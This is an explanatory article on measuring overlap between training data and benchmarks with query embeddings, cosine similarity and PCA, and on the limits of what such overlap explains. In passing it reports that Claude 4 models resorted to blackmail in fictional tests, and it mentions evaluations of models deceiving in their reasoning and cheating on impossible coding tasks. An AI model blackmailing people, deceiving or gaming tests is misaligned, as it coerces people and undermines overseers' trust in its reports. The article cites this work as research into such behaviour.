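# Comparing Training Data and Benchmarks with Query Embeddings and PCA: How to Measure Overlap and What It Can Explain

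## What a coverage analysis is and which claims it is used to support

A coverage analysis compares the inputs in a language model's training data with the inputs in a benchmark to measure how much they overlap. Training data is the text, and sometimes the images, that a model learns from. It usually comes in stages, starting with pretraining on a very large body of general text. Post-training then uses smaller sets of instructions, conversations and problems. These come with either answers to imitate or a reward, which is a rule that scores the model's own answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A query is the input a model receives in one training or test item. It consists of the user's request and any system prompt, tool descriptions, earlier turns and images that come with it.

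People run coverage analyses to help explain why a model scores well on a benchmark. Its training data may have contained the test questions or similar ones, or it may have learned something general. For instance, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) plots training images alongside images from seven benchmarks, finds that the training images leave several benchmarks largely uncovered, and concludes that the gains on those benchmarks "arise from transfer rather than distributional overlap".

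### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the PCA view

An embedding is a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers that represents a text or image. A separate neural network f, the embedding model, computes the embedding e = f(x) for a query x. Its developers train it to map similar inputs to nearby vectors. Similarity here is a loose mixture of topic, vocabulary, style and intent. The individual numbers in a vector rarely have a meaning of their own.

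The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and three queries had the embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3), each with length 5. To get the cosine similarity of a and b, we multiply their matching numbers, add the results to get 12 + 12 = 24, and divide by the product of their lengths, 25, which gives 0.96. For a and c, the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Only direction matters, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, have a similarity of exactly 1. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but what counts as a high value depends on the embedding model.

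Embeddings can have a thousand dimensions, too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of embeddings varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation. A PCA view plots each query by its position along these two directions. Queries far apart in the plot are also far apart in the full space, but queries that appear close may differ along the directions the plot drops. A typical PCA view, in *CondRelBench* (2026), shows paragraphs from PubMed, Reddit and a synthetic source in visibly different regions. The paper treats the plot as exploratory because two dimensions alone cannot establish that the sources are separate. Visible gaps often have mundane causes. In a PCA view in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a set of Reddit posts is clearly separated from two sets of news articles and reports. The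 paper suggests that this is probably due to topic and writing style, since the Reddit posts describe personal dilemmas in casual prose and the other sets contain formal reporting.

### The steps

1. Sample. The analyst picks training queries and benchmark queries, anywhere from a hundred per dataset to the whole corpus.
2. Embed. One embedding model turns all of them into vectors.
3. Project or measure. The analyst either draws a two-dimensional plot or computes a number in the full space. A common number is the similarity between each benchmark query and its nearest training query, averaged over the benchmark. Another is a coverage score, the share of benchmark queries that have a training query within a stated distance.
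4. Interpret. The analyst draws a conclusion about the model from the plot or the number.

The first three steps show how two samples compare under one embedding model. Any explanation of the evaluated model's benchmark score comes in the fourth step and needs premises that the first three do not provide.

### Four claims

(a) *The benchmark items did not leak into training.* Such leakage is called contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates, which contain a test item verbatim up to formatting, from semantic duplicates, which are worded differently but teach enough to solve the test item if one learns to solve them. *MathAgent* (2026), a paper on synthetic maths problems, reports that its training set is on average no closer to the test sets than other training sets are, and concludes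 that no additional leakage occurred.

For the claim to follow, the comparison must include everything the model trained on, leaked items must appear as near neighbours, and a few leaked items must noticeably change the summary number. An average fails the last condition. If 980 of 1,000 benchmark queries have a nearest neighbour at 0.25 and the other 20 are in the training data word for word, the average is 0.265, which looks harmless. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a question similarity of 24.1% and takes it as support for the view that its gains come from its method and not from contamination, which seems premature. *SciResearcher* (2026) is more careful with a similar figure. Its conceptual training questions have an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.272 to the benchmarks, against 0.259 between the benchmarks themselves. It concludes only that direct memorisation is unlikely,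 and leaves open what was in the pretraining data. Counting every near neighbour as a leak is the opposite mistake. *IronLLM* (2026) guards against it by counting a training item only when it matches the benchmark item in both meaning and what it tests.

(b) *The gains are transfer, because the benchmark lies away from the training data.* Yang and colleagues drew this conclusion from their plot. It requires that distance in the embedding space track difference in what a model has to learn, that no earlier training stage supplied the nearby material, and that the content of the new data caused the gain. Even if all three hold, the gain may not extend beyond the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation shallow when training on duplicates of some benchmark items also raises scores on unseen items of the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Telling shallow gains from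 broad ones requires scores on other tests, which a plot does not provide.

Gains from distant data do occur. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) divided text generated by a Qwen model according to each sample's highest similarity to any item in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One model was trained on the samples below 0.35 and another on those above it, and their learning curves were nearly indistinguishable. Low similarity therefore did not prevent a gain, and something other than similarity must explain it. The explanation might be mathematical reasoning, or it might just be a habit of setting out answers in a certain form, which few people mean by "transfer".

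(c) *The model will do well, because the training data covers the benchmark.* In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) call the general version of this claim the similarity hypothesis, which holds that a task should be easier for a model if its data resembles the pretraining data. The inference is sound only if nearby queries require the same ability at about the same difficulty and training has taught the model good answers to them. The first condition can easily fail. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for neighbours of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, they found many exact duplicates, but most of the other close matches were far easier puzzles of the same kind. A coverage score would count both the duplicates and the easier puzzles as coverage.

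(d) *The low score is due to a gap in the data.* For this claim to hold, the gap has to exist, filling it has to raise the score, and rival causes have to be weaker. An empty region in a plot and a low score are only enough to suggest the hypothesis. After Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attributed the behaviour mainly to safety training that was almost entirely chat and had no examples of the model using tools. They also considered that the behavioural training might have rewarded the bad conduct by accident, or that the conduct might have spilled over from training on other abilities. They then changed the training data to test these explanations.

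Together, these claims can explain almost any result. If a benchmark lies far from the training data, the analyst can attribute a rise in score to transfer and a score that stays low to a gap in the data. If the benchmark lies close, the analyst can attribute a rise to coverage or to leakage. An analyst who chooses an explanation only after seeing the scores has therefore tested very little. Writing down beforehand which result would count against the claim would help.

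### Senses of "out-of-distribution"

Claim (b) is usually stated in terms of distributions. Test items are in-distribution when they come from the same source, by the same process, as the training items, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares the two cases for classifiers that flag malicious prompts. On unseen items from datasets that had also supplied training items, one classifier reached an AUC of 0.997, where AUC is the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. When the researchers held out whole datasets from training, its AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.3% to 8.8%. A classifier can rely on quirks of a source when its training and test items both come from that source.

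Classifiers have fairly distinct kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not, from semantic shift, where classes appear that were absent from training. This scheme fits language models badly because they have no fixed list of classes and, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out, the distribution of natural language is hard to define. They are also pretrained on much of the internet, so hardly any input is certain to be new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy setting by training a model from scratch on machine-written stories with essentially no typos and then giving it stories with typos, which can't be done with a large commercial model.

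The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes in language, domain and task as the shifts that cause problems for language models. For coverage analyses, it is more useful to distinguish four senses of "out of distribution".

- Different wording or topic. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, gave a model a small amount of extra training on health conversations only and found improvements on tests outside health, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks.
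- Different task format. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. In the test, the model itself faces the dilemma and has tools to act with. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these chats did as much good as a dataset 28 times larger whose scenarios resembled the test.
- Different skill. Yauney and colleagues took posts from two web forums, one on bicycles and one on theoretical computer science. In one task the model had to name the forum, and in the other it had to tell whether the author had posted before or after noon. The posts were nearly as similar to the pretraining data in both tasks. The first was easy, and on the second the model did no better than chance.
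- Different behaviour being rewarded. Training may reward truthful answers to patients, while the test measures whether a model deceives in its written reasoning.

A benchmark can be far from the training data in one of these senses and close in another. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI note that their tests use different datasets, formats and graders from the training data, but that tests of deception and of cheating at code may draw on the same tendency towards honesty as training in truthfulness. They regard that possibility as part of their hypothesis, so whether their tests are out-of-distribution depends on the sense chosen. Distance also matters within each sense. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that a two-way split between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is too coarse, and considers how far out a test lies.

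### What a query embedding leaves out

A query embedding reflects the query's wording and topic, and its format where that is visible in the input. A training item also includes an answer in supervised training or a reward in reinforcement learning, but the embedding f(x) depends only on the query x. Replacing every right answer in a training set with a wrong one would therefore leave the PCA view of its queries unchanged.

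Real training runs come close to this thought experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model on conversations with a reward for beneficial behaviour and another on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. The first model improved significantly on 7 of 10 representative tests, while the second did not improve significantly on any. Kutasov and colleagues kept the kind of scenario the same and varied the answers. Training on answers that merely avoided the misconduct reduced the rate of misconduct in their tests from 22% to 15%, and training on answers that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%. A coverage analysis of the queries could hardly have distinguished the better dataset from the worse one.

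The embedding also does not depend on which model is being trained. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, a small Qwen model gained most from text it had generated itself, less from text by a larger model in the same family, and least from text by models of another family. Embedding the answers along with the queries captures some of the missing information, because right and wrong answers then get different vectors. In reinforcement learning, the answers can't be embedded before training because the model writes them during training. The reward is a rule for scoring those answers, and an analyst can at most embed the text of that rule.

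## Choosing the queries to sample and the model that embeds them

An embedding reflects only the text the embedding model receives, so the first decision is which part of each training or benchmark item to embed.

### Which text counts as the query

The query text taken from a conversation can be the last user turn, all the user turns, or the full context with the system prompt, tool descriptions and the assistant's earlier replies. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much such choices can matter. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of three public chat collections (WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat) a conversation came from, where guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 68.8% from the first user turn alone, 72.5% from all the user turns, and 94.2% when it also saw the assistant's replies, probably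 because the replies reveal which assistant wrote them. The same collections can therefore look moderately or almost completely separate depending on which text is used, so a coverage analysis that doesn't state its query text is hard to interpret.

Agent tasks make this worse, because the system prompt and tool descriptions can be far longer than the request. Many embedding models compute one vector per token and average the vectors. A 50-token request that follows 4,950 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions supplies 1% of the vectors in that average. Two agent datasets with the same tools will then look similar almost regardless of what the users ask for.

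For claims about topics or skills, it is usually better to embed the user's request alone. Claims about format also require the full context. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tools to otherwise unchanged requests affected their training results, and embeddings of the requests alone would not reflect the added tools.

Training and benchmark items also need to be formatted the same way before they are embedded. If a benchmark adds a sentence to every question about how to format the answer, and the training data has no such sentence, that addition alone will move their embeddings apart. Spiesberger and colleagues adjusted the format of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, to suit each comparison. They embedded the exercises and their solutions separately to compare them with pretraining text, but joined them to compare them with instruction data, where each item also consisted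 of a prompt and a response.

### Which training stage to sample

Some stages of training can overlap with a benchmark much more than others. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the reinforcement learning data. They found none in the preference data from the stage before, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. An analyst who sampled only the preference data would have missed the contamination.

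Pretraining data has no queries in the ordinary sense, so the analyst has to cut documents into pieces and compare those with the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues used pieces of 50 to 2,048 tokens. Outsiders cannot sample the training data of most commercial models at any stage. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can still analyse their own fine-tuning data, but that analysis does not cover the data the model learned from earlier.

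### Drawing the sample

A uniform sample gives every item the same chance of selection, so small sources may barely appear in it. Olmo 3's pretraining data comes to about 6,250 GB and its three post-training datasets to about 4.4 GB, so a uniform sample of 10,000 equally long pieces would include about seven from post-training. A stratified sample avoids this by fixing in advance how much to draw from each source. Spiesberger and colleagues took 1% of the pretraining data, keeping its mix of sources, and all of the post-training data. To estimate a percentage for the whole corpus from a stratified sample, the analyst has to weight each source's result by that source's true share.

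If one template with different names filled in makes up a third of a dataset, it will shape the plot. Processing also leaves marks on datasets. In LMSYS-Chat, 28.2% of conversations contain placeholders where the publishers had removed names. Suh and Chang deleted such markers, and when they put them back, their classifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.7%. They also filtered out boilerplate prompts and removed duplicates, both within each dataset and between datasets. A coverage analysis should follow the same steps but keep duplicates between the training data and the benchmark, because those are the items a leakage check is meant to find. Reporting how many training items each template accounted for is also useful, since the model trained on all the copies.

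Each dataset can contribute the same number of queries or a number proportional to its size. Proportional samples are suited to describing what the model mostly saw. For comparing two training sets, equal samples are better, because a larger sample gives each benchmark query more chances of a close match. This raises the average similarity to the nearest training query even when the extra data is of the same kind.

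Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and software often cuts off the excess without a warning. It usually cuts the end, so a prompt that opens with a long document can lose the question that follows. In the worst case, every item in a dataset starts with the same system prompt, that prompt is longer than the limit, and all the items get the same embedding. An analyst can avoid this by embedding the request separately, or by splitting long inputs into pieces and keeping the best match among them. Either way, the write-up should include the share of inputs that exceeded the limit.

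### How many queries are enough

The answer depends on what the sample is for. Suppose that a share p of training items duplicate some benchmark item. A random sample of n items then contains at least one duplicate with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a duplicate rate of 4 in 10,000 (p = 0.0004). At that rate, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one duplicate is 1 − 0.9996¹⁰⁰, or about 4%. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples. Its last column shows how high the true rate could be if a sample of n contained no duplicates. This limit is roughly 3/n, the rate at which such a sample would have a 5% chance of containing none.

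| Sample size | Expected duplicates | Chance of at least one | Rate still plausible if none turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 7,500 | 3 | 95% | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | 20 | over 99.9% | 0.006% |

A sample of 1,000 with no duplicates is therefore weak evidence that the full training set has few. At a rate of 0.3%, a training set of 2 million items would contain 6,000 duplicates.

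Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst recognises every duplicate and compares the sample with the entire benchmark. If the analyst uses only a tenth of the benchmark, and the duplicates are spread evenly over its items, the effective rate drops to 0.4 in 10,000 and the analyst must sample about 75,000 training items to have a 95% chance of finding a duplicate.

Stratifying by source helps when duplicates cluster in one source, as the ZebraLogic copies did. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data has about 169,000 prompts, and its three post-training datasets together have about 2.4 million items. If there were one copy of each of the 495 leaked puzzles, a sample of 1,000 from the pooled data would have about an 18% chance of including a copy, while a sample of 1,000 from the reinforcement learning data alone would have about a 95% chance. However, the analyst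 would have to guess the right source or sample them all.

Topics are much easier to find than leaked items. A sample of 100 queries has less than a 1% chance of missing a topic that makes up 5% of the data. A small sample can therefore produce a plot that shows the main topics, but such plots mislead people about leakage because the sample is far too small to rule out leaked items. Ruling them out requires searching the full dataset, which is often feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 GB of text in about two days on eight H100 chips, and at that speed the 4.4 GB of post-training data would take less than an hour.

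### What the embedding model was built to match

Developers usually train an embedding model on pairs of texts, raising the cosine similarity of texts that belong together and lowering it for texts that don't. The choice of pairs determines which texts get similar embeddings. A model trained for search places a question near passages that answer it, while a model trained on paraphrases places two wordings of the same sentence near each other. Neither is trained to group maths problems by the method that solves them, although that kind of similarity is closer to what a coverage analysis is meant to measure.

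Many models also expect an instruction before the text, such as a request to find passages that answer the question. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, ran 25 embedding models with and without such instructions. For each pair of texts, such as a question and its answer, they counted how many of the two texts' ten nearest neighbours corresponded, then checked whether models with more overlap also scored better on the task. With instructions, the rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.945 on a set of science questions but fell slightly on most other datasets. So the instruction affects which texts end up as neighbours, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

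Search models often add the instruction to queries but not to documents. If a coverage analysis follows that default, treating benchmark items as queries and training items as documents, it adds a difference between the two sets that was not in the data. Giving both sets the same instruction, or none, avoids this.

Length normalisation is a simpler matter. It divides each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. Cosine similarity stays the same, but straight-line distance and PCA can change. For normalised vectors,

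‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so distance and cosine similarity put neighbours in the same order. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the previous section, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. After normalisation their squared distance is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08. Without normalisation, a PCA view may partly show differences in vector length that the cosine scores in the same paper ignore. Normalising first keeps the two consistent.

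### Crowded embeddings and centring

In some embedding models, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This is called anisotropy. For example, suppose the average embedding of a large sample is (10, 0), and two queries have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting the average from both, which is called centring, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a similarity of −1.

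Real data can shift almost as much. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research papers, found a median similarity of 0.833 between two arbitrary papers. The median fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean, removed the direction of greatest variance and rescaled each dimension. They consider removing that direction the decisive step. However, subtracting the mean alone makes the average dot product between pairs about zero, so a median near zero doesn't prove that the repair worked.

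 A threshold such as "similarity above 0.8" therefore depends on any centring as well as on the embedding model.

The mean to subtract is that of the pooled sample, because subtracting each dataset's own mean would erase the average difference between the training data and the benchmark, which is a large part of what the analysis is meant to measure. Standard PCA centres the data automatically, but cosine similarity does not. This difference alone can make a PCA plot and a similarity score disagree, even when both come from the same raw embeddings.

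Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when crowding matters, using 19 models and 19 ways of comparing vectors. Parupudi counts a model as crowded when a single dimension holds more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine similarity improved the rank correlation with reference labels by an average of only 0.001 in the ten well-spread models, compared with 0.055 in the nine crowded ones. Normalising the vectors barely changed this, but removing the dominant directions mostly restored the performance of cosine similarity. Most models built for embedding were well spread and most plain language models were crowded. The exceptions were E5-Mistral, an embedding model that was crowded, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model that was not. Measuring crowding is therefore safer than inferring it from the type of model.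 Another quick test, used in *CASE* (2025), is to compute the cosine similarity of every embedding with the mean embedding. Values bunched near 1 indicate crowding.

Stronger corrections, such as full whitening, are riskier. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which amplifies directions that carry mostly noise. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025), whitening made every model in the comparison perform worse. Centring is enough for most coverage analyses, and reporting results with and without it takes little extra work.

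### Style, source and format

Embeddings capture more than topic, so a gap between training data and a benchmark may have little to do with what the items are about. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, the Reddit posts stood apart from the news datasets, and they did differ in topic. A topic model found that words like "girlfriend" and "love" dominated the posts, while words like "club" and "liverpool" dominated one of the news sets. Format may also have contributed. An example in the paper shows a Reddit post stored with field names such as "subreddit" and "site", and if the embedding model received the same string, those names would have helped to separate the posts from the news datasets.

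Other studies have tried to hold some of these factors fixed. In *ChEmbed* (2025), researchers matched passages from two collections of chemistry texts for length, and a classifier could still tell the collections apart from their embeddings with 93.6% accuracy. Using only word and character counts gave 47.1%, which is chance level. The researchers note that genre, topic, formatting and origin could all contribute to the difference. Suh and Chang matched pairs of chat datasets on topic, on what the users wanted, on how they followed up, and on length. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 74.9% and 83.2%, where chance is 50%. This shows that two datasets can have the same topic breakdown and still have distinguishable embeddings. The remaining difference may not all be style, because broad topic labels can hide differences within a topic.

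The cleanest design varies topic and style separately. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) used 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey, each in a different style, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many topics in one style. GPT-4o rewrote each set in the style of the other. This gave four groups of texts, with topic and style each either uniform or varied, and the researchers measured how widely each group spread in 12 embedding models. Varied topics increased the spread in nearly every test, but style had a less consistent effect. When the topics varied, adding varied styles increased the spread in all 12 models. When the topic stayed the same, six of the 12 models placed the English texts significantly closer together if their styles varied than if they shared one style. The researchers measured spread after compressing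 the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, which can distort distances, so some of the disagreement may come from the compression.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) assembled 96 datasets to test how well embeddings capture style, with tasks such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Embedding models built for meaning consistently did badly. This evidence points in the other direction from the results above, but is compatible with them.

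Telling a Reddit post from a news report relies on much coarser cues than telling one author from another. An embedding model that misses fine differences in style can still separate two datasets by their general register.

An analyst who suspects that style explains a gap can test this with the rewriting design. A language model rewrites a hundred benchmark queries in the style of the training data, and the analyst checks that the problems are still the same, then embeds the rewritten queries. If they fall among the training queries, the gap was mostly due to style.

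### Using the trained model's own activations

The analyst can use activations, the vectors that the language model itself computes while processing a text, instead of a separate embedding model. Suh and Chang did this with Qwen2.5-7B. Activations make sense when the analyst wants to know how a particular language model represents the queries, because a separate embedding model can't show this. For example, the analyst could use them to test whether the language model processes a benchmark's puzzles much like the puzzles in its training data.

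An outside embedding model is better for finding duplicates or comparing several models. Its developers trained it so that similarity between embeddings is meaningful, and it applies the same measure to every model. Using activations also requires more decisions, such as which layer to read and how to combine the tokens. Suh and Chang chose these settings by how well the classifier then identified the source dataset, which may exaggerate the distance between datasets. Crowding is another concern with activations. In Parupudi's tests, switching from cosine similarity to the best alternative gained 0.067 on Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.004 on an embedding model of the same size.

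The activations should come from the model before the training under study. Training changes how a model represents the queries it trains on, so activations collected afterwards reflect both the overlap between the training data and the benchmark and the effects of the training itself.

### Repeating the analysis with a second embedder

Embedding models differ in how they represent style, and sometimes in which texts they place close together, so a result from one model may be specific to that model. Rerunning the whole analysis with a second embedding model from a different developer, ideally with a different base model and training pairs, is a way to check this. The sample, query text and centring should stay the same.

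Before running the second model, the analyst should write down the conclusion from the first as a claim that the second run could contradict, such as "benchmark A lies farther from the training data than benchmark B" or "most of the closest matches are the same items". The analyst should then check that claim with the second model rather than compare raw similarities, which will differ between the two. The report should name both models and state whether the conclusion held. If it held in only one, the data does not settle the question. Agreement gives only some reassurance, because two embedding models trained on similar pairs can make the same errors.

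## Making a PCA view and testing whether it is stable

PCA reduces an embedding of a thousand or more numbers to two coordinates that can be plotted. It has few settings, but its result depends on the fitting sample, which is the set of embeddings used to compute the plotted directions. Two analysts with the same training data, benchmark and embedding model can therefore produce plots that seem to contradict each other if they use different fitting samples.

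### From embeddings to a plot

Let the fitting sample consist of n embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, each with p numbers.

1. Centre the data. Compute the mean m of the sample and subtract it from each embedding, which gives xᵢ = eᵢ − m.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. This is a p × p table whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
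3. Find the two leading eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector is a direction v, here of length 1, for which Cv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The variance of the sample along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv, which for an eigenvector equals λ. The eigenvector v₁ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and v₂ has the greatest variance among the directions perpendicular to v₁.
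4. Project. Plot each query e at the point with coordinates v₁·(e − m) and v₂·(e − m).

The directions v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal components. The explained variance of the plot is the share of the fitting sample's total variance that lies along the two plotted components:

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)

Most software skips step 2 and applies a singular value decomposition to the centred data, which gives the same directions. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) describes both methods. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so two runs on the same data may produce plots that are mirror images of each other.

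Two components usually capture only part of the differences between queries. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) measured how many components were needed to explain 90% of the variance in the embeddings of two instruction datasets. Vision-Flan, which pairs images with instructions, needed 379 components for embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. OpenHermes, a text dataset, needed 553 for embeddings with 2,560 dimensions.

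Other kinds of data can be reduced to a few dimensions with far less loss. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) used a method related to PCA to plot the predictions of about 150,000 snapshots of image classifiers in training. Three dimensions captured 76% of a quantity similar to explained variance, and 50 captured 98%. How much a plot captures depends on the data, so an analyst has to check it each time.

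### How the size of each dataset changes the axes

Suppose a share w of the fitting sample is benchmark queries and the remaining 1 − w is training queries. Let d be the benchmark mean minus the training mean. The overall mean m is the weighted average of the two means, so the benchmark mean is m + (1 − w)d and the training mean is m − wd.

Each query's deviation from m has two parts: its deviation from the mean of its own group, and that group's deviation from m. When we multiply these out and average, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a group's own mean add up to zero within the group. This leaves

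C = W + w(1 − w)² ddᵀ + (1 − w)w² ddᵀ = W + w(1 − w) ddᵀ

where W is the average of the two groups' own covariance matrices, weighted by their shares. The matrix ddᵀ adds variance only along the direction in which the groups differ. How much it adds depends on w(1 − w), which is 0.25 for equal shares and 0.0099 when the benchmark makes up 1%. The same gap between the same datasets therefore adds about 25 times as much variance in a balanced sample.

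For example, suppose both groups have variances of 9, 4 and 1 on three perpendicular axes, and the benchmark is shifted by 5 on the third axis. The shift is five standard deviations on that axis, so the groups hardly overlap.

With equal shares, the third axis has a variance of 1 + 0.25 × 25 = 7.25, the second largest, so PCA plots the first and third axes, and the benchmark appears as a separate cluster. These two axes explain (9 + 7.25) / 20.25, or 80%, of the variance.

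If the benchmark makes up 1% of the sample, the third axis has a variance of only 1 + 0.0099 × 25, or about 1.25. PCA drops it and plots the first and second axes, on which the two groups have the same mean. The benchmark now lies on top of the training data, and the two plotted axes explain 13 / 14.25, or 91%, of the variance.

| Benchmark share of fitting sample | Variance on third axis | Axes plotted | Explained variance | Gap visible? |
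|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.25 | 1 and 3 | 80% | yes |
| 20% | 5.00 | 1 and 3 | 78% | yes |
| 10% | 3.25 | 1 and 2 | 80% | no |
| 1% | 1.25 | 1 and 2 | 91% | no |

The data are equally separated in every row, but the plot with the highest explained variance has no visible gap. The plots at 50% and 10% both explain 80% of the variance, yet they give opposite impressions. Explained variance measures how well the plot represents the variation in the fitting sample. When the benchmark is a tiny part of that sample, a plot can represent the benchmark badly with almost no loss of explained variance.

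The switch happens when the variance along the third axis, 1 + 25w(1 − w), passes the second axis's variance of 4, at a benchmark share w of about 14%. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would rarely reach that share. For example, a benchmark of 500 items combined with 100,000 training items has a share of 0.5%.

The shares also affect how far each group is from the origin. With two groups, as McVean points out, the larger one is closer. If the benchmark makes up 1% of the points and the group means are 5 apart, the training mean is 0.05 from the origin and the benchmark mean is 4.95 from it. Swapping the sample sizes would swap these distances, so they are not evidence that the training data is typical and the benchmark is an outlier.

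### The same problem in population genetics

Geneticists have used PCA to compare groups of people since the 1960s, and they have disputed how sample sizes affect the results. Elhaik (2022), in *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased*, made up an example with a known answer by treating colours as populations. Red has the coordinates (1, 0, 0), Green (0, 1, 0), Blue (0, 0, 1) and Black (0, 0, 0). With equal samples, PCA places the three primary colours at the corners of a triangle and Black in the middle, and explains 88% of the variance. Someone using the plot to infer ancestry would wrongly conclude that Black is a mixture of the other three.

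Elhaik then tried five samples with unequal numbers of each primary colour. Black landed closest to Blue, Red, Red, Green and Blue in turn, which was always the colour with the fewest points, as expected from the formula above. Red and Black differ only on the red axis. In one of the samples, Red made up 10 of the 460 points, which gives that axis a variance of about 0.02. PCA drops roughly that axis, so Red and Black end up in nearly the same spot. A small benchmark can end up on top of a large training set for the same reason.

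PCA plots of human genomes showed similar reversals. With samples of 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 Asians and 20 Oceanians, the East Asians looked like a mixture of the other groups. With 10 Europeans and 15 Asians instead, the Europeans appeared on a line between Africans and East Asians. Enlarging all the groups by about the same factor did not change the plots, which fits the formula because it depends only on each group's share of the sample.

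Elhaik concludes that PCA results are easy to manipulate and that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation. William Amos, a geneticist not involved in the work, says in the Technology Networks article *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified* that researchers who run PCA several times will be tempted to choose the output that makes the best story.

A reply on GitHub, dshriner's *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, reworks the colour example with code that separates rotating the data onto the eigenvectors from discarding some of them. Rotation alone preserves every distance. If we keep all three components, Red and Black are a distance of 1 apart whatever the sample sizes, so the contradictions arise only when the analyst discards a component. McVean had already derived the effect of sample size 13 years earlier, and had shown that nine populations arranged in a grid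 appear as a grid when the samples are equal in size and as a distorted grid when they are unequal.

Elhaik's examples are strong evidence against inferring relationships from two components, but weaker evidence against PCA itself. McVean recommends subsampling the groups to similar sizes, which would prevent the reversals. But this would not have corrected the original plot, where the groups were already equal in size and Black still sat in the middle of the triangle.

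### Choosing the fitting sample

A coverage analysis can fit PCA on the training data, on the benchmark, or on a pool of both. In the three-axis example, fitting on either group alone leaves the third axis with a variance of 1, so the gap disappears from the plot.

Fitting PCA on the training data alone keeps the axes fixed, so the analyst can add one benchmark after another and compare their positions. But the plot then shows only the directions in which the training data varies a lot. If the training data is all in English and the benchmark is in Finnish, the plot may not show the difference in language, because language does not vary within the training data.

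Anyone adding queries to a fixed plot has to subtract the fitting sample's mean from them, not the new queries' own mean. *Resampling-based evaluation of a 79-SNP panel for hybrid classification across generations* (2026), a study of European and American lobsters, is a good example. It computed the centring, scaling and components from the real animals only, then applied all three unchanged to simulated hybrids.

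A plot fitted on the benchmark shows how benchmark items differ from each other. It suits narrower questions, such as whether the training data reaches both the easy-looking and the hard-looking end of a benchmark, but it is risky as evidence of coverage. If the benchmark consists of geometry problems and its main directions are problem length and the number of figures, cooking recipes of similar length may well land among the geometry problems, because the plot leaves out the directions that separate recipes from geometry.

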